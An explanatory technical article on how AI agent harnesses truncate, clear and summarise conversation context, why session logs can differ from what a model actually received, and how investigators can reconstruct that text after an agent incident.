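# How compaction, truncation and memory summaries separate an AI agent's log from what the agent saw

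## What the model reads at each step and what the session log keeps

A large language model takes text as input and produces text as output. An AI agent is an application that uses such a model to do a task by letting it request actions, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model that carries out those actions and returns the results. Most harnesses also keep a session log, often called a transcript, which stores the messages, tool calls and tool results.

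When an agent does something harmful, an investigator usually starts with the session log. The log is a good record of what happened but a weaker guide to what text the model received when it chose an action. In a long session, the software shortens and rewrites older text before passing it to the model, while the log may keep the original in full. An instruction can therefore appear on the first line of the log but be missing from the text the model acted on.

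### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's software agent, runs. The harness assembles a text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model either answers the user or requests a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A step is one call to the model together with the reply or tool request that comes back. A single sentence from a user can lead to hundreds of steps.

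*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a short case in which a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file, main.py. At the first step, the model gets the system prompt (fixed instructions about its role and operating rules), the definitions of the tools it may use, and the user's sentence. It requests the contents of main.py. At the second step, it gets all of that again, plus its first reply and the contents of the file, and it requests a patch. At the third, it gets everything again, plus confirmation that the patch was applied, and it requests a test run. The long test output pushes the total past the threshold at which Codex shortens the conversation. Codex then has to remove something before the fourth step, and that could be the decision about the fix, the details of the failing tests or the user's original request.

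The harness has to resend the full conversation history with each request because the model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface developers use to reach its models is stateless by default. At step 50, the model can still use what happened at step 1 because the harness has sent that text again with every request. The history does not have to be true. The same page tells developers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and the model has no other copy of the conversation to check them against. Message threads, a feature in beta, are a partial exception to the resending. The provider stores the conversation, and each request carries only the new messages, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request.

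Much of what the model reads at the first step does not come from the user. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of the sandbox with rules on when to ask for permission, optional instructions from a configuration file, further instructions gathered from several places, and a note of the current directory and shell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does something similar, and Anthropic warns in its guide to the context window that some of the window's content never appears in the user's terminal.

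### Why harnesses shorten the context

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens that the input and reply can total at one step. In Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit is one million tokens for most of the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others, and the system prompt, tool definitions, messages, tool results, images and the model's own reasoning all count toward it. If the input alone is too long, the provider rejects the request with an error, so a harness that never shortened the input would eventually stop getting replies.

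In practice, harnesses act before that point because accuracy and recall get worse as the input grows. Both Anthropic and Tirmazi et al. call this effect context rot. Tirmazi et al. add that the usable limit, which they call the "effective context window", is often much smaller than the nominal one. The similarly named effective context, defined below, is a text rather than a size.

Because every request repeats the whole conversation, the total data a harness sends grows with the square of the session's length, as Bolin concedes. Providers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation, but only where the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Codex is therefore designed to add to the end of the prompt wherever it can. If the user changes the working directory mid-session, for example, Codex adds a message with the new directory and keeps the old one, so the model receives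 both.

Most deployed agents keep the raw history in storage, but after the first summary they give the model only the shortened version and build each later summary on the one before. They do this because writing a fresh summary from the complete history at each step would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost and time for a session of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000. At the prices of Claude Fable 5 (10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 per million output tokens), the call costs 13 dollars, and at about 65 tokens a second the model needs some 26 minutes to write the summary. Reusing earlier computation could lower the input cost but not the output cost.

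### The effective context

A context edit is any operation that makes the text given to the model differ from the session so far. Harnesses use truncation, which drops the oldest messages or part of one long message by a fixed rule; clearing, which replaces an old tool result or block of reasoning with a placeholder or with nothing; and compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model has written. The effective context is the exact text that the model was given at one step after all of these. For step *t*:

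$$E_t = P + T + f(L_t, M_t)$$

Here the plus sign puts one text after another. *P* is the system prompt, *T* is the tool definitions, and *L* is the session log up to step *t*. *M* is memory, text that the harness keeps outside the conversation and inserts into it, such as a file of project instructions or the agent's own notes. The function *f* applies all context edits so far, in the order they happened, whether the harness or the provider made them.

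If nobody has edited anything and there is no memory, *f* returns the log unchanged. The effective context is then *P*, *T* and the log in sequence, and anyone who has all three can rebuild it by copying. Claude Code stores each session as a file with one record per line (*claude code session continuation*, 2026), but Zechner (2025) found that these files contained *L* without the system prompt (*P*) or the tool definitions (*T*). To get them, he altered Claude Code's network function so that it wrote every request and response to disk.

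Once there are edits, the order matters, because each works on the output of the one before. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, a method for training agents that summarise their own history, write the uncompacted context before action *t* as

$$h_t = (I, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where *I* is the system prompt and task instruction, each *a* a reply from the model and each *o* the result that came back. After a compaction the model gets

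$$\tilde{h}_t = (I, m_t, a_{t-k}, o_{t-k}, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

with a summary *m* in place of everything but the instruction and the last *k* exchanges. A second compaction summarises this shorter text, first summary included. An investigator who misses one edit will therefore get the later contexts wrong too.

Suppose a model has a window of 20,000 tokens and its harness compacts the context whenever the input would exceed 16,000. The system prompt and tool definitions take up 3,000 tokens. In a 100-token message, the user tells the agent to remove outdated files from a shared folder and to ask before deleting anything. The request to ask first is a standing instruction, a rule meant to apply for the rest of the session. Each step adds a tool call and its result, which total 2,000 tokens. Before step 8 the input would reach 17,100 tokens, so the harness has a model summarise the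 user's message and the first six exchanges in 400 tokens, and it keeps the seventh exchange word for word. The summary covers which subfolders the agent has listed and which files look outdated, but it omits the request to ask first. At step 10 the agent deletes the files without asking.

| Step | Context copied from the log (tokens) | Effective context (tokens) | Standing instruction in the effective context? |
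|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15,100 | 15,100 | yes |
| 8 | 17,100 | 5,400 | no |
| 9 | 19,100 | 7,400 | no |
| 10 | 21,100 | 9,400 | no |

The log still opens with the user's message, so someone who reads it from the top will conclude that the model had an instruction to ask and disobeyed it. At step 10, the reader can at least infer that an edit took place, because 21,100 tokens could not have fitted into the window. At steps 8 and 9, the copied version would have fitted, and the log shows no sign of the edit unless the harness wrote a boundary record, an entry that marks where a compaction took place.

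Whether the model sees the request to ask first at step 10 can depend on a single detail of the harness. Jiang and colleagues' rule always keeps the task instruction, so the request would have reached the model word for word. If the user had added it at step 3 instead, it would have reached the model only if the summary kept it. The first lines of the log can be identical in all these sessions.

### Four questions behind "the agent saw it"

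The claim that an agent "saw" a piece of text conflates four questions: whether the text was in the session log, whether it was in the request the harness sent, whether the provider passed it to the model, and whether the model used it. Only the third is about the effective context, and a yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next.

The toy session shows how the log differs from the request. It is easier to overlook that the prompt can also differ from the request, because the provider helps build it. Bolin notes that OpenAI's server decides the order of the first items and supplies the content of the system message. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that clears old tool results and old reasoning after the request arrives and before the prompt reaches the model. On its older models, Anthropic also strips reasoning from previous turns without the developer asking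 for it.

On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug caused every later request in such a session to keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the rest. The agent kept working, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing", and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problem at first, and the company took over a week to find the cause. Anyone who had rebuilt the model's context by copying the conversation history would have included the discarded reasoning and seen no explanation for the odd choices.

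The answer is less clear when the agent read a rule in a file early on and could have read it again. After a compaction, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the files the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently changed, and a file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path, without its contents (Anthropic's guide gives both limits). If the rule was in a long policy document, the model had the document's name but not the rule when it acted. It could have opened the file, but its context may have contained nothing to suggest doing so. So the answer to the third question is no, even though the rule was available. A log can settle this if it records the compaction and every file read after it, including those the harness performs on its own. The copy on disk today can't replace those records, because someone may have changed it since.

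Whether a rule survives compaction also depends on where it is stored. Claude Code loads project instructions from files named CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's description of the loop, the file at the top of the project is included again in every request. Anthropic recommends it for persistent rules because instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction. Instruction files in subfolders, and rules tied to particular paths, enter the conversation only when the agent works on a matching file, and compaction then summarises them with the rest of the conversation.

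A summary may also keep a rule but reword it. For example, "Ask before deleting anything" might become "the user prefers caution with deletions". The effective context then contains some of the rule's content but not its wording, so a yes or no answer to whether the rule was there would be misleading. Quoting the text the model received is more useful. This is possible if the log stores the summary verbatim, but not if it records only that a compaction happened. Summaries can also get facts wrong. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* reports a Claude Code session in which a timeout killed a script before it could write its output to disk, but the summary recorded partial results. A model continuing from such a summary cannot tell confirmed outcomes from summarised ones, and its next actions may be reasonable given the false statement it read.

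In other cases the model gets text that the log lacks. OpenClaw, an agent system, can add information about its running state to the prompt for a turn, but it stores a separate version of the user's visible messages without the addition. Someone reading those stored messages will miss text that may have influenced the reply. Providers insert text too. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's interface puts the size of the context window into the system prompt and, after each tool call, adds a notice of how many tokens remain. The harness never sends these notices, so even a complete capture of its requests, like the one Zechner made, would not contain them. Their absence from the log is therefore no evidence that the model did not get them. Anthropic publishes the form of its notices, so an investigator who knows about them can reconstruct them with some confidence, but this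 is not possible for undocumented insertions.

Finally, the agent may have broken a rule that was present word for word. With a full record of the effective context, the answer to the first three questions is then yes, but the fourth remains open. The rule may have been in a very long input, where recall is weaker, or it may have conflicted with another rule, in which case Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", according to Anthropic's advice on writing instruction files. The log can show the conflicting rule, but not whether the model used the text. Any explanation the agent gave afterwards is further model output, not a record of what happened inside the model.

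The fourth question does have a measurable version, which compares what the model would do with and without the missing text. Jiang and colleagues define the distortion that a summary causes as the difference between the model's behaviour given the compacted context and its behaviour given the original:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\right)$$

In this expression, π is the model's probability distribution over what it will write next, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Jiang and colleagues add it up token by token over everything the agent writes until the next compaction. They use the total as a training signal, so that the model learns to write summaries that preserve its later behaviour. For an investigator, the total measures something narrower than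 whether the model used the rule. A value near zero means that losing the text made little difference to what the agent was likely to do, and a large value means that the loss changed the agent's behaviour, though not necessarily toward the harmful act. Computing it requires both full contexts and the model's probability for every token, but a session log alone contains neither the compacted context nor the probabilities.

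## Truncated messages and cleared tool results

A model's summary is hard to reproduce because the model may word it differently each time. Truncation and clearing follow fixed rules, so applying the same rule to the same log always gives the same text. An investigator with the complete session log can therefore recompute what these edits left in the model's context at a given step, provided they know the exact rule, the settings, the token-counting method and the software version. A small error in any of these can make the reconstruction include a tool result that wasn't in the model's context, or omit one that was.

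### Sliding windows and cut outputs

A sliding window keeps the last *N* messages, or the last *N* tokens, and drops everything older. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* documents a milder version for Inspect, its framework for testing models. As of February 2026, Inspect's trim strategy has a default threshold of 90% of the model's context window. When the input reaches that threshold, the strategy keeps all system messages, the input messages and 80% of the conversation messages. Each later round discards more of the oldest ones. Since the rule counts messages rather than tokens, the space it frees depends on how long the oldest messages are.

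A provider can reject a request that contains a tool call without its result, so TanStack's compaction library keeps each call paired with its result. An investigator who counts back exactly *N* messages to find the edge of the window can therefore be off by one, which matters if the disputed message is there.

Other rules cut a single long tool output. In Docker's agent harness, a developer can cap the size of each tool result. The harness then replaces the middle of any oversized result with a marker. It does this as it adds the result to the session, so a log written after that point matches the effective context, but neither contains the full output. If the cut removed a warning from the middle of a long build output, the model never saw it, and an investigator has to look for it outside the session, for example by running the build again.

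### Clearing old tool results and reasoning

Tool results are the obvious thing to clear because they take up most of the space. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a harness for software repair. Clearing normally leaves the tool call in place, so the model can still see that it opened a file, but not what the file contained.

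By default, Anthropic's service for clearing tool results starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 input tokens. It clears the oldest results first and keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results. Developers can change both numbers, exempt particular tools, set a minimum amount to clear, or have the service remove the calls as well as the results. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, has the same defaults in its *ClearToolUsesEdit*. Inspect's edit strategy also keeps three tool uses, but its default threshold is 90% of the context window. On a model with a window of one million tokens, Inspect would clear nothing until the input reached 900,000 tokens.

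OpenClaw never clears results from the last three assistant turns. It also never clears anything before the session's first user message, because that is when the agent reads its own instruction files. Some harnesses clear in batches. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), which compares ways of managing an agent's memory, describes a harness that waits until the next call would exceed a token budget, then clears the oldest results until the context is below half that budget. Between clearings, the provider can keep reusing earlier computation.

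Reasoning blocks have separate rules. When a developer switches on Anthropic's reasoning-clearing strategy without choosing a number of turns, the default depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all turns. Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the last turn's. Inspect's edit strategy clears reasoning before tool results, and by default it keeps one turn of reasoning. As a result, the model may see very different amounts of its own earlier reasoning in two sessions with identical logs.

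On Anthropic's newest models, a harness that changes an earlier turn can invalidate the reasoning blocks in every later assistant turn. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, Anthropic rejects requests that replay an invalidated block unless the developer has opted to have such blocks dropped. If they were dropped, an investigator who reproduces only the harness's edit would mistakenly leave them in the rebuilt context. Anthropic's server-side clearing does not invalidate reasoning blocks.

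### Recomputing a cleared context

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, clears old tool results. The harness keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output and clears older output only if doing so would free at least 20,000 tokens.

Suppose six tool results are old enough for the rule to cover, with sizes of 15,000, 12,000, 10,000, 8,000, 14,000 and 9,000 tokens, newest first. The first three add up to 37,000. The fourth brings the total to 45,000, over the 40,000 budget, and the description doesn't specify whether that result is kept. If the code adds each result to the total before comparing it with the budget, it clears the fourth result. If it compares first, the total is still 37,000 and the result stays.

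| Tool result, newest first (tokens) | Total including this result | Code adds, then compares | Code compares, then adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 15,000 | kept | kept |
| 12,000 | 27,000 | kept | kept |
| 10,000 | 37,000 | kept | kept |
| 8,000 | 45,000 | cleared | kept |
| 14,000 | 59,000 | cleared | cleared |
| 9,000 | 68,000 | cleared | cleared |
| Tokens freed | | 31,000 | 23,000 |

Either way, the harness frees more than 20,000 tokens, so the clearing goes ahead. But if the 8,000-token result was a policy document that the agent later violated, the model could still see the policy under one version but not the other. The difference can also affect whether the other results are cleared. Had the oldest result been 5,000 tokens instead of 9,000, code that adds first would have cleared three results and freed 27,000 tokens, whereas code that compares first would have had only 19,000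 tokens to free and cleared nothing.

A Chinese-language walk-through of OpenCode's source code, *opencode 上下文压缩(Compaction)机制*, shows that the version it covers adds a result's tokens to the total before checking the limit, so it clears the 8,000-token result. The walk-through also gives conditions missing from the short description. The code skips the two most recent user turns (Salle and colleagues mention only one), never clears output from a tool named "skill", and stops when it reaches a summary or a result it has already cleared. If it must pass two user turns before clearing anything, it would clear nothing in a session with a single user message, however long the agent worked. Salle and colleagues replaced OpenCode's compaction logic with their own strategies, so their runs may not have followed the same code.

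The order of events also matters, because the code stops when it reaches a result it has already cleared. Suppose the harness has cleared the last three results in the table, and a new result of 6,000 tokens then becomes old enough to count. The 10,000-token result now brings the total to 43,000, which makes it a candidate, but the harness keeps it because clearing it alone would free too little. An investigator who applied the rule once to the whole log would find 41,000 tokens to clear and would wrongly remove the 10,000-token result as well. To avoid this, the investigator has to apply the rule at every point where the harness did, in the same order. OpenCode also records the time at which it cleared each result, so an investigator can use those times instead.

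The sizes are only as accurate as the token counter. *session* (2026), the documentation of a Go package that reimplements parts of OpenCode, describes OpenCode's estimate as the number of characters divided by four. Suppose the sizes in the table came from the provider's own tokenizer, and the text averaged three characters per token. OpenCode would then estimate each result at three quarters of its size. Only the 14,000-token and 9,000-token results would lie beyond the budget, and they would count as 17,250 tokens together, so the harness would clear nothing. TanStack uses the same estimate.

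Inspect counts tokens with the provider's own method for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Grok models, and with a general-purpose tokenizer for the rest. It looks up each model's context window size in a built-in database. If a model is missing, Inspect prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens. Its 90% threshold would then be 115,200 tokens, even if the model could take in a million. Recomputing such a session therefore requires knowing what the database contained at the time.

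Whether any clearing happened can depend on the software version. *opencode — Compaction Deep Dive* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026), a set of notes on OpenCode's code in March 2026, lists the clearing of tool results as on by default, while the Chinese walk-through lists it as off. OpenCode's current documentation, *Compaction*, describes a second version that has replaced the rule with summaries. The new version still accepts the old "prune" setting, but OpenCode lists it as having no effect. With the same configuration file and the same log, the context can therefore be cleared under one version and intact under the next.

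Whether tool results were cleared can also depend on the version of any software between the harness and the provider. LiteLLM, for example, is a gateway that passes requests on to many providers' models. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, the gateway has cleared tool results for OpenAI models on one of its request paths since version 1.109.0. Earlier versions dropped the instruction on that path without a warning, so a saved request that asks for clearing doesn't prove that clearing took place.

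This assumes that the log still holds the original results. OpenCode, OpenClaw and Inspect keep them, and Anthropic's server-side clearing leaves the developer's copy of the history unmodified. Other harnesses write the edit back into the record. The edits in Pydantic's *Compaction*, part of a Python library for agents, persist into the run's message history. Documentation from f5xc-salesdemos describes a harness that uses the same 40,000 and 20,000 thresholds as OpenCode but then rewrites its session storage, leaving a note of how many tokens it removed. Such a log shows what the model had after the clearing, but it misleads about earlier steps. The model may have read a full document at step 5 where the rewritten log has only a placeholder, so a reader could conclude that the agent never saw it.

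Anthropic's service clears tool results outside the harness, but its response to each request reports how many tool uses it cleared and how many tokens that removed. Because the service clears the oldest results first, an investigator who knows which tools were exempt can usually infer which results were removed. Anthropic also lets developers count the tokens in a prompt after clearing without running the model, and an investigator can check a rebuilt context against that count. A mismatch reveals an error in the reconstruction, but the wording could be wrong even if the counts match, because Anthropic's page describes the placeholder text without quoting it.

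### Clearing compared with summarising

*The Complexity Trap* tested whether summaries were worth their extra cost. Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, with five model configurations and up to 250 turns per task. One arm kept the full history. A second cleared every tool result older than the last ten turns but kept the agent's reasoning and actions, a method the paper calls observation masking. In the third, a model summarised 21 turns at a time and the harness kept the last ten word for word.

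| Model | Solved: full history / masking / summary (%) | Cost per task: full history / masking / summary (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 / 15.0 / 16.0 | 1.12 / 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0 / 24.6 / 24.8 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 / 54.8 / 53.8 | 1.29 / 0.61 / 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 / 35.6 / 36.0 | 0.41 / 0.18 / 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4 / 36.4 / 31.4 | 0.56 / 0.24 / 0.25 |

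Masking was the cheapest option in four of the five configurations and solved about as many tasks as summarising did. The margins of error are about three to four and a half percentage points, so most of the differences in solve rate between the two are too small to mean much. By the paper's own test, both methods significantly lowered the solve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, contrary to its general claim that neither does. A hybrid of the two methods cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

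Masking by turns is also easy to recompute because it requires only the turn numbers, not a token counter, though a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity" also requires a count of the missing lines.

Salle and colleagues later narrowed this result, pointing out that the 2025 sessions were much shorter than theirs and that both methods always kept the original task prompt, so the agent could not lose the rules in it. In their tests on longer tasks, with models from 2026, agents that combined clearing tool results with summaries scored close to agents that used summaries alone. Discarding reasoning before the summary was riskier for some models. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall.

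In other kinds of work, clearing alone may not be enough. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that itemises expense reports. The agent fully itemised 71.0% of them with the full history and 79.0% with older tool results pruned. It reached 91.6% when the harness kept the last five tool calls and added a short summary of earlier progress, which used only 3.4% more tokens than pruning alone. With the summary, the agent stopped too early less often. The test covered only about 50 tasks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than their order.

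*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) found that the benefit of masking for search agents also depends on the conditions. It defines a stale result as one that has fallen outside the window, because a result that looks useless now may matter if the agent changes its plan. Its rule exempts error messages from failed tool calls so that the agent can still learn from them. An investigator recomputing a context under such a rule has to know which results the harness classed as errors.

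*Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) proposes replacing the placeholder with soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model takes in directly and that correspond to no words. Its method, LOHA, keeps recent tool results as text and converts the older ones to soft tokens. For those older results, the model saw no text that an investigator could recover. At best, an investigator could recompute the numbers, which would require both the log and the same trained compressor.

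## Summaries that replace the conversation and notes that outlive it

Truncation and clearing leave the model with parts of the original log, whereas compaction gives it new text written by a model called the summariser. The summary may contain sentences that appear nowhere else in the log, and only a saved copy can prove its wording. Many agents also write notes to files, which can influence sessions days later. Notes are easier to find than summaries, but they change, so the version an investigator collects may differ from the one the model read.

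### How automatic compaction works

Most coding agents follow roughly the same procedure:

1. After a step, the harness counts or estimates the tokens in the conversation.
2. It compares the total with a threshold, often about 90% of the context window. Below the threshold, nothing changes.
3. Above it, the harness sends the conversation to the summariser with an instruction to write a summary for whoever continues the work.
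4. It drops the old messages from the working conversation, though the log may keep them.
5. It builds a new conversation from the system prompt, the summary, any messages it keeps word for word and any files it reads again. The agent then carries on.

*Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025), a survey of four coding agents, found that Codex's code builds the new history from the initial context, up to 20,000 tokens of recent user messages, and the summary. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and the harness compacts at 181,000. If the initial context takes 12,000 tokens, the user's messages 3,000 and the summary 2,000, the next request contains 17,000 tokens. The 166,000 tokens of tool results, replies and reasoning now reach the model only through the summary.

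The threshold must be below the limit because the summariser usually reads the whole conversation at once. The conversation sent to OpenAI's compaction service must fit within the model's context window, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction*. Docker's harness defaults to 90%, as Inspect does, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*. For Codex, badlogic found limits of 180,000 tokens for some models and 244,000 for others. In *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) derived thresholds near 90%, which OpenAI has not published.

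Estimates of Claude Code's compaction threshold differ. badlogic put it at about 95% of the context window in December 2025. zhanghandong's *Auto-Compaction*, a chapter based on reading the code, gives about 167,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, or 83.5%. Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives about 967,000 of one million, or 96.7%. The last two both leave about 33,000 tokens free, so Claude Code may reserve a fixed number of tokens instead of a fixed share of the window. If so, an investigator who assumed a 90% threshold on a one-million-token window would place the compaction 67,000 tokens too early.

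Settings can greatly change the compaction threshold. Claude Code users can set their own with a command such as "/autocompact 500k". In Docker's harness, the developer can assign the summary to a cheaper model, and if that model has a smaller window than the agent's, the harness bases the threshold on the smaller window. An agent with a one-million-token window would therefore compact at about 180,000 tokens, or 18% of its window, if its summariser had a 200,000-token window.

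Compaction doesn't always depend on a threshold. Users of Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Docker's harness can start it with a "/compact" command, and Claude Code also compacts some conversations that the user has left idle. Claude Code users can also choose a message and summarise only the conversation from there on, or only the conversation up to there. Summarising from the chosen message on keeps the opening instructions word for word and condenses the recent work, the reverse of the usual result. If a single file or tool output refills the window straight after each summary, Claude Code stops compacting after a few attempts and shows an error, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

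### What each agent keeps

Harnesses differ most in what they pass on word for word. The entries for Codex, OpenCode and Amp (Sourcegraph's coding agent) come from badlogic's December 2025 survey, and those products may have changed since. The other entries come from the developers' documentation.

| Harness | Text the model gets word for word after compaction | Who writes the summary | What the user can see |
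|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Project instructions, up to five files, the skills the agent has used | A model | A boundary message, for developers who read the output stream |
| Codex, on the user's machine | Initial context, up to 20,000 tokens of recent user messages | A model the harness calls | A warning about accuracy |
| OpenCode | No earlier messages | A model | A separate summary of at most two sentences |
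| Docker's harness | Not specified | The agent's model, or one the developer picks | A "compacting…" indicator and, on request, the latest summary |
| Inspect, summary strategy | System messages and input messages | The agent's model, or one the developer picks | Full history stays available to the developer |
| Amp | No automatic compaction | A second model, when the user asks for a handoff | The user starts the handoff |

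Codex's rule preserves recent user messages but not tool results. In the earlier example of the shared folder, the request to ask before deleting was in a 100-token user message, so Codex would have kept it word for word until later user messages added up to about 20,000 tokens, which a few pasted error logs could do. A rule from a policy document could survive only through the summary, because the document reached the model as a tool result.

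Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Code leave it unclear whether recent messages survive compaction verbatim. In its account of the agent loop, Anthropic states that compaction keeps the most recent exchanges and key decisions intact, but its guide to the context window describes manual compaction as replacing the conversation with a structured summary. If the user gave an instruction two steps before the compaction, a reader can't tell from the documentation alone whether the model then received the instruction itself or a paraphrase.

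After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, as Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains. If someone edited the file during the session, the model gets the new version instead of the one it first read. Claude Code also removes block-level comments from the file before inserting it, so a rule inside such a comment never reaches the model this way, even though an investigator would find it in the file.

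Skills, which are instructions the agent loads when it needs them, partly come back after compaction. Anthropic keeps only the start of long skills and, once the total size passes a limit, drops the ones the agent used longest ago. A prohibition near the end of a long skill can therefore disappear while the instructions above it remain. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the list of available skills doesn't come back, so the agent may not know about skills it hasn't used yet.

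### What the summariser is asked to write

The harness's prompt to the summariser affects what the summary keeps. Codex's prompt, as badlogic copied it from the code, covers progress and decisions, constraints and user preferences, remaining work and any critical data, with an instruction to be concise. OpenCode's covers similar items, plus the files the agent is modifying and the reasons for technical decisions. Inspect's default prompt, as UK AISI describes it, covers the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve, but has no separate item for constraints.

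Neither Codex's prompt nor OpenCode's includes an instruction to keep the user's exact words, so a summariser can follow its instructions and still turn a precise rule into a vague preference. Both prompts also call for a short text that covers the whole task, which leaves the summariser limited space for both work in progress and rules that haven't come up yet.

Users can influence the summary too. In Claude Code, they can give the manual command a focus, such as "/compact focus on the API changes", and the summariser reads the project's instruction file, where a team can list what to preserve. Inspect lets developers add instructions or replace the prompt. Identical conversations can therefore get summaries with different priorities, and an investigator would need the focus text to understand why.

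The harness usually also tells the model how to treat the summary. Codex introduces it as the work of another language model that started on the problem, even though the same model may have written it. According to barazany.dev's *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, Claude Code tells an agent that was working on its own to continue without acknowledging the summary or recapping the work, so an agent's silence about a compaction isn't evidence that there wasn't one. OpenCode adds a message telling the agent to continue if it has next steps, which a reader of the log could mistake for an instruction from the user.

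What the user sees may not be what the model received. OpenCode writes a short summary for display and a separate, detailed one for the model, so a screenshot of the short summary isn't evidence of what the model received. Docker's harness shows the exact text the model received, but only for the most recent compaction. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot CLI, a terminal coding agent, can notify a script before it compacts, but the script can't change or stop the compaction. Claude Code offers a similar hook, which a developer can use to archive the full conversation first.

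Even a saved summary may not have reached the model whole. OpenClaw stores its summaries in the session history, according to *Context Window & Compaction*, a copy of its documentation. But when OpenClaw passes an existing session to a new Codex thread, it includes the saved summaries only up to a size limit and warns that it can truncate oversized ones. If it does, the saved version contains text that the model in the new thread never received.

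Like compaction, delegating work to a subagent can replace a conversation with a summary. In Claude Code, the main agent can give part of a task to a subagent, which has its own context window. The main agent gets back the subagent's final report and a small amount of metadata, but not the files the subagent read. If the report leaves out a warning from one of those files, the main agent never sees the warning, even though the session's full records may contain it.

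### Repeated compaction

A long session may go through many compactions, each usually working from a context that already contains the previous summary. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the *n*th summary is

$$m_n \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, m_{n-1}, \sigma_{n-1}, q)$$

Here *I* is the system prompt and task instruction, *m* with the subscript *n* − 1 is the previous summary, σ is the sequence of exchanges since then, and *q* is the instruction to summarise. The symbol ∼ means that the model samples the summary from its distribution π. The formula doesn't include exchanges from before the previous compaction, so the next summariser can't restore anything the previous summary left out.

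Suppose each compaction independently has a 90% chance of keeping a particular rule. The rule then survives five compactions 59% of the time and ten compactions 35% of the time. Real chances are unlikely to be independent, since a rule that one summary states prominently may be more likely to reach the next. Still, once a summary drops a rule, it stays gone unless something outside the chain of summaries brings it back.

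A lost rule can return if the user repeats it, the agent rereads the policy document, or the harness inserts the project's instruction file. Codex's retained user messages work in the same way. The full log could also restore the rule, but harnesses seldom use it for this. Inspect, for example, keeps every message in its core history, but when it compacts a second time, it detects the existing summary and summarises only what came after.

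Errors also pass from one summary to the next. If the first summary lists a backup as complete when the agent had only started it, the second summariser takes this as fact. By the third summary, any wording that would let the model question the claim may be gone.

An investigator therefore needs the summary the agent had at the step in question, not just the latest one. If the agent deleted files at step 120 and the harness compacted at steps 80 and 150, the investigator needs the summary from step 80. When an intermediate summary is missing, the others still narrow down when information was lost. A rule that appears in the first summary but not the third was dropped at the second or third compaction, assuming nothing restored it in between. If the harmful act happened between those two compactions, the investigator can't tell whether the model still had the rule.

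### Models trained with compaction

Some researchers now train models on sessions that include compaction. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a working limit of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions per session. The model wrote its own summaries, and after each one the harness kept only the latest exchange word for word.

The training added the distortion signal described earlier to the usual reward for completing the task. Compared with models trained on task success alone, the model trained this way scored 4.6 percentage points higher on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching, and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. It also made fewer tool calls. The advantage was clearer under a 16,000-token limit, which forced the model to compact more often.

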